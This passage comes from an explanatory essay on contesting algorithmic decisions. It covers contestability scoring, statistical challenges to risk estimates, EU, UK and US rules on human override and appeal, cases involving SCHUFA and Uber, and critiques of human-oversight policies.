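These weights can produce strange results. In one example, a hospital's radiology system scores 0.551 even though patients have no formal way to appeal. Replacing its model with one that is understandable by design would add 0.15, but letting patients as well as clinicians contest its results would add only 0.06. A system could score zero for both openness and ease of contestation and still reach 0.81.

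A weighted total is also a poor measure of a process that fails if any step is missing. Stewart lists five such failures: the person gets no reason, no evidence to test the reason, no forum, no standards for the reviewer to apply, or no correction after a successful challenge. Excellent explanations cannot make up for the lack of a forum. A hospital would learn more from finding the weakest step than from calculating a total.

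Neither proposal came with evidence that it helps affected people. Alfrink and colleagues called their framework preliminary and a starting point for testing. Moreira and colleagues assigned the radiology scores themselves and acknowledged that their method relies on subjective assessments. A useful test would give some patients a system based on one of these designs and measure whether they found more real errors, and got them corrected, than patients without it.

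### How to challenge a probability

If a hospital discharges a man with an estimated 5% risk of harm and he comes to harm, that is slight evidence against the estimate. If his family believes the true risk was 20%, the harm was four times as likely under their figure as under the hospital's. Someone who had given the family a 10% chance of being right, and the hospital a 90% chance, should now give the family about 31%. That may justify a closer look at the estimate, but it is far from proof that the hospital was wrong.

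The family has a better chance if it challenges how the hospital produced and used the number. Ruth could do the same with her 30%:

| What to challenge | Question | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Are the recorded facts correct? | Her husband has died |
| Comparison group | Whose records produced the estimate? | Most past patients could put weight on the injured leg |
| Calibration | Was the software right about people like her? | How many patients with the same surgeon's order still needed care on day 17? |
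| Threshold | How did the insurer weigh each mistake? | A 50% threshold treats ending care she needs as no worse than paying for care she doesn't |
| Use of the score | Does it measure what the rules require? | Her policy covers care she needs, but the software learned from how long other patients stayed |

Calibration can provide strong evidence because it uses many outcomes. In the invented hospital records, 15 of the 100 confused patients came to harm. If each had faced the 3% risk that the software predicted, and the cases were independent, the chance that 15 or more would come to harm is less than one in a million. A confused patient could use this to challenge his estimate, even though nobody can calculate his exact risk.

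The challenger should choose the comparison group before seeing the results. Even if the software is perfectly calibrated, someone who checks 100 groups will find about five where the gap between predicted and actual outcomes is large enough to occur by chance only one time in 20. There may also be too few similar patients to test, and the hospital usually holds the records.

One solution is to require the organisation to show that it has checked its tools' accuracy. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged assessment tools that the prison service had not validated for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had breached its duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information was accurate. The prisoner did not have to prove that any of his scores was wrong.

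Challenging the threshold or the use of a score is different from challenging an error of fact or prediction, because a reviewer who handles only Ruth's case may have no power to change a rule that applies to every patient. Ruth may therefore need a regulator or a group lawsuit like the one in Idaho. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* treats the threshold as an ethical choice and deliberately limits its account to errors of fact and prediction.

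## Laws on human override and the right to contest

Some laws require organisations to give their staff the power to override software, while others give the affected person a right to demand a review. EU law covers override mainly in the AI Act of 2024 and the right to contest mainly in the GDPR, and a person can be protected by one but not the other.

### EU rules on override, explanation and contest

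Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can argue about how much oversight a given product needs. For software that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

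Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so a hospital could train an overseer well, give her full authority and still send her more cases than she can read.

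Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can apply even when a person made the final choice. But it does not give the affected person a right to have the decision reviewed. Someone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, but the regulator does not have to reopen the decision.

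The right to an explanation also covers fewer systems than the duty of oversight. It applies to a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage and health insurance pricing. Hospital discharge software would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and medical devices are not on that list. The 79-year-old man's doctor could then override the 3.4% estimate, but Article 86 would not entitle the man to an explanation of it.

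The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so it is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

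Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the case is complex.

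The AI omnibus did not change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate amendment that would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Mills & Reeve, still lists contract, legal obligation and consent as the only grounds available in the EU and does not mention any such change.

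### When a score counts as a decision

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a customer known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

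According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the case, C-634/21, was the first about Article 22 to reach the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

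The ruling makes a scoring company responsible for a number that its customers treat as decisive. It does not define "strongly". The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but many scores have less influence. Frequent agreement with a score also doesn't prove that staff relied on it. A claimant would ideally compare staff decisions made with and without the score, but only the organisation can run that comparison.

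### What the company has to explain

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's finances as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, and CK went back to court.

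In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company might show how much a change in the data would have changed the result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote think is unlikely to be enough on its own to support a challenge. A company might therefore satisfy the court and still leave the customer without evidence of an error. But the court also said the explanation exists to help people use their right to contest, so judges have a reason to demand more when a counterfactual reveals nothing useful.

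The court dealt with trade secrets by requiring the company to give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. Like the Idaho lawsuit, this could reveal faults that customers could not find by changing their own data, but only if the regulator or judge has the expertise to recognise them.

### The Uber drivers

Dutch courts had to decide whether a human review was real. Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, the company said that software had first detected signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made each decision under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts too.

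A court accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and uncontested statements count as proven in Dutch civil cases (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The rule disadvantages people who can't know what happened inside the company.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Turner (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

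The appeal court also ruled on the right to an explanation, in this case and two linked ones about how Uber and its competitor Ola matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the companies had to disclose which factors they used and roughly how much weight each had, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act, which EU legislators added later, should partly close this gap for the uses it lists.

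The Dutch rulings give companies an incentive to interview drivers, because an interview can take a case outside Article 22 and so remove the driver's rights to contest the decision and to see the factors behind it. The driver gains something in return only if the interviewer listens and can change the outcome, rather than always following the software. A court would need to know what happened after many such interviews to tell which is the case.

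Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that, after the drivers won, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied, and imposed a penalty of €584,000.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different group of drivers. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber's system had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. These suspensions and closures counted as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, CNIL. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the Dutch authority counts a human review only if it can change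 the outcome.

Uber denies that it closed accounts permanently by automated means, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A fine this large may deter other companies, but it goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation for lost earnings have to bring their own claims. A foundation has begun a collective action over Uber's automated pay and trip allocation, described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, but no court has ruled on it yet.

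### The UK and the United States

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can make automated decisions based on its own legitimate interests, as Mills & Reeve explains. It must tell people about the decision and let them contest it, including through human review. Decisions that use health data still face tighter limits, so the change matters more for lenders and employers than for hospitals.

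The United States has no general equivalent. Its rules depend on the industry, the state and sometimes the type of insurance.

| Rule | Who can override | Who can contest | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Staff whom the organisation assigns to oversight | Nobody directly; some people can demand an explanation | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer, when the person asks for one | The affected person, if the decision was solely automated | The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex |
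| UK data protection law | A reviewer, when the person asks for one | The affected person, if no human was meaningfully involved | As in the EU |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, before a denial | The patient, under separate appeal rules | Usually 180 days to appeal |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A doctor or other qualified professional, before a denial | The patient | For a fast review, noon on the day before cover ends; otherwise 65 days |
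| California privacy rules | A person with authority to change the decision | The consumer, by opting out or appealing | From January 2027; the business has 15 working days to act on an opt-out |
| US federal agency policy | Trained agency staff | The affected person, "when appropriate" | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually and use independent medical judgement before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The director can't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The final text doesn't single out AI, so this rule also covers a nurse's summary. California has had a similar law, SB 1120, since January 2025. It reserves decisions about medical necessity for doctors and other licensed professionals, and bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care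 on those grounds. Texas and Nebraska have also restricted insurers' use of software to refuse care.

A doctor's signature is a weak safeguard by itself, as the complaints about one of naviHealth's doctors suggest. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is an improvement, but a regulator would need to know how long each review took, since a medical director who signs 120 denials in an eight-hour day has an average of four minutes for each.

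These state laws also do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. It also overrode several of the claims in the Lokken case. Federal rules in force since 2024 require the insurer to consider the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare said that year that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending nursing-home care. Under this standard, an insurer could not end Frances Walter's care solely because of her 16.6-day forecast. An insurer can still use a forecast to decide whose records to examine first.

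California's privacy regulations come closest to a right to object in advance. From January 2027, a business that uses software to replace human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare must tell people beforehand and usually let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with authority to reverse the decision. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The regulations do not cover insurance decisions or most hospital records.

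Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, which covered insurance and healthcare, gave people who received an adverse decision the right to correct their data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then took up a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, with a start date of January 2027. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to the appeal rights Coloradans have.

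Federal agencies follow a White House budget office memo, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test such systems, train their operators and arrange human oversight and appeals, and must stop using any system that falls short. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and affected people can enforce little of the memo in court because it is an internal policy.

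### Driverless vehicles and weapons

A review that can take a month is too slow to prevent a collision. Laws on driverless vehicles instead specify who can stop or direct them. Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate approval rules.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle remotely. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, suggest possible manoeuvres and wait for the supervisor to approve one. It must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger other people, so the car can override the supervisor, but only to be more cautious. This rule would have helped in Austin only if the Waymo car had still detected the danger after its remote assistant's mistake.

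California's AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, requires self-driving cars to let emergency workers speak to a remote operator, who must be able to stop or move the car. Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to redirect them. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes cars with a "user-in-charge", who must take over when the car signals, from cars without one, which a licensed operator oversees. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

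All these powers belong to operators or officials. A cyclist has no right to object before a driverless car passes her, and such a right would be impractical to use. Communities can object, but companies don't have to comply. In late 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. A pedestrian's main legal protections are therefore the permit a regulator issues before the car arrives and a claim for damages if it hits her.

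The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders can exercise judgment earlier, by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the limits they set, it must break off or request further instructions.

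The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by targeting objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery like the one that shot down the British Tornado. The directive would not give the crew of a misidentified plane a way to object.

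### Green's case against human oversight

Many of these laws assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, tested that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 policy documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight official guidance documents, and ten documents about American criminal-justice scores and the Allegheny child-welfare tool. The mildest policies restrict only decisions that software makes alone. Others require that staff remain free to override the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

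Green finds that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they let an agency adopt a faulty or unjust tool on the grounds that a person will check it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

The evidence on human overseers supports the word "reliably", but the successes of the Allegheny workers and the intensive-care doctors show that overseers can be effective in some settings. A policy that only requires oversight gives an agency no way to know whether its own overseers are effective.

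Blame sometimes falls on the human operator, as Green predicts. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not the company after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In the Dutch litigation, by contrast, Uber pointed to its risk team, but the appeal court examined what the team had done and held the company responsible.

### Do the regulators' tests answer him?

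European regulators have tried to define meaningful human involvement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, asks whether reviewers can use relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, correct its data and override its result. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a reviewer could see that he had been at the dentist. In another, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. The draft warns that an organisation's interests can prevent meaningful intervention in this way. NaviHealth's targets for its case managers would raise the same concern.

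The draft also notes that a score can make a sound judgement hard to defend. A recruiter may interview an applicant, conclude that she lacks leadership skills, and doubt himself because software gave her a 9 based on her cover letter. His reasons come from experience and are difficult to put into words, while the score looks exact.

EDPS sets a more demanding standard, under which oversight is meaningful if it improves the system's decisions and effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Its account of the UK's 2020 exam grades shows how oversight can fail when overseers lack authority. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

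The EDPS standard addresses Green's first complaint in principle, because an organisation would need evidence that its overseers help. Counting overrides is not enough. Suppose an insurer's doctors review 1,000 proposed denials and rightly reverse ten. That count doesn't show how many wrongful denials they missed. If independent doctors then examine a random 100 of the other 990 and find 15 wrongful denials, about 150 mistakes probably got through, and the review caught roughly one in 16. An organisation that skips this measurement breaks neither document, because the Dutch draft lists testing and monitoring among its topics but says it is not a checklist, and the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

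His second complaint, that oversight makes bad tools acceptable, is harder to answer. The Dutch draft explicitly excludes the question of whether an algorithm is appropriate for a given process. It warns that a long list of questions about human intervention can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however well someone reviews it. But an agency could still answer every question satisfactorily while using a tool it should not have bought.

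EDPS is closer to Green on blame. It warns organisations not to use a human to deflect accountability. It also argues that it is not enough for operators to know a system's limits, because the system itself should have safeguards against use beyond them. That puts part of the responsibility on designers. Prosecutors, courts and employers still decide whether the operator takes the blame, and a regulator's guidance does not bind them.

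Green would require a government agency to publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. The nearest EU rule is Article 27 of the AI Act, which will require public bodies and some companies, including life and health insurers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe their oversight measures and notify a regulator, but they need not show that the measures work or get approval.

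His proposal would have forced Idaho to defend its Medicaid formula before cutting anyone's budget, and it would give affected people a say before they are harmed. It covers only governments, so it would not apply to private insurers or car companies. Public involvement can also produce an odd compromise, such as Pennsylvania's stripped-down sentencing tool.
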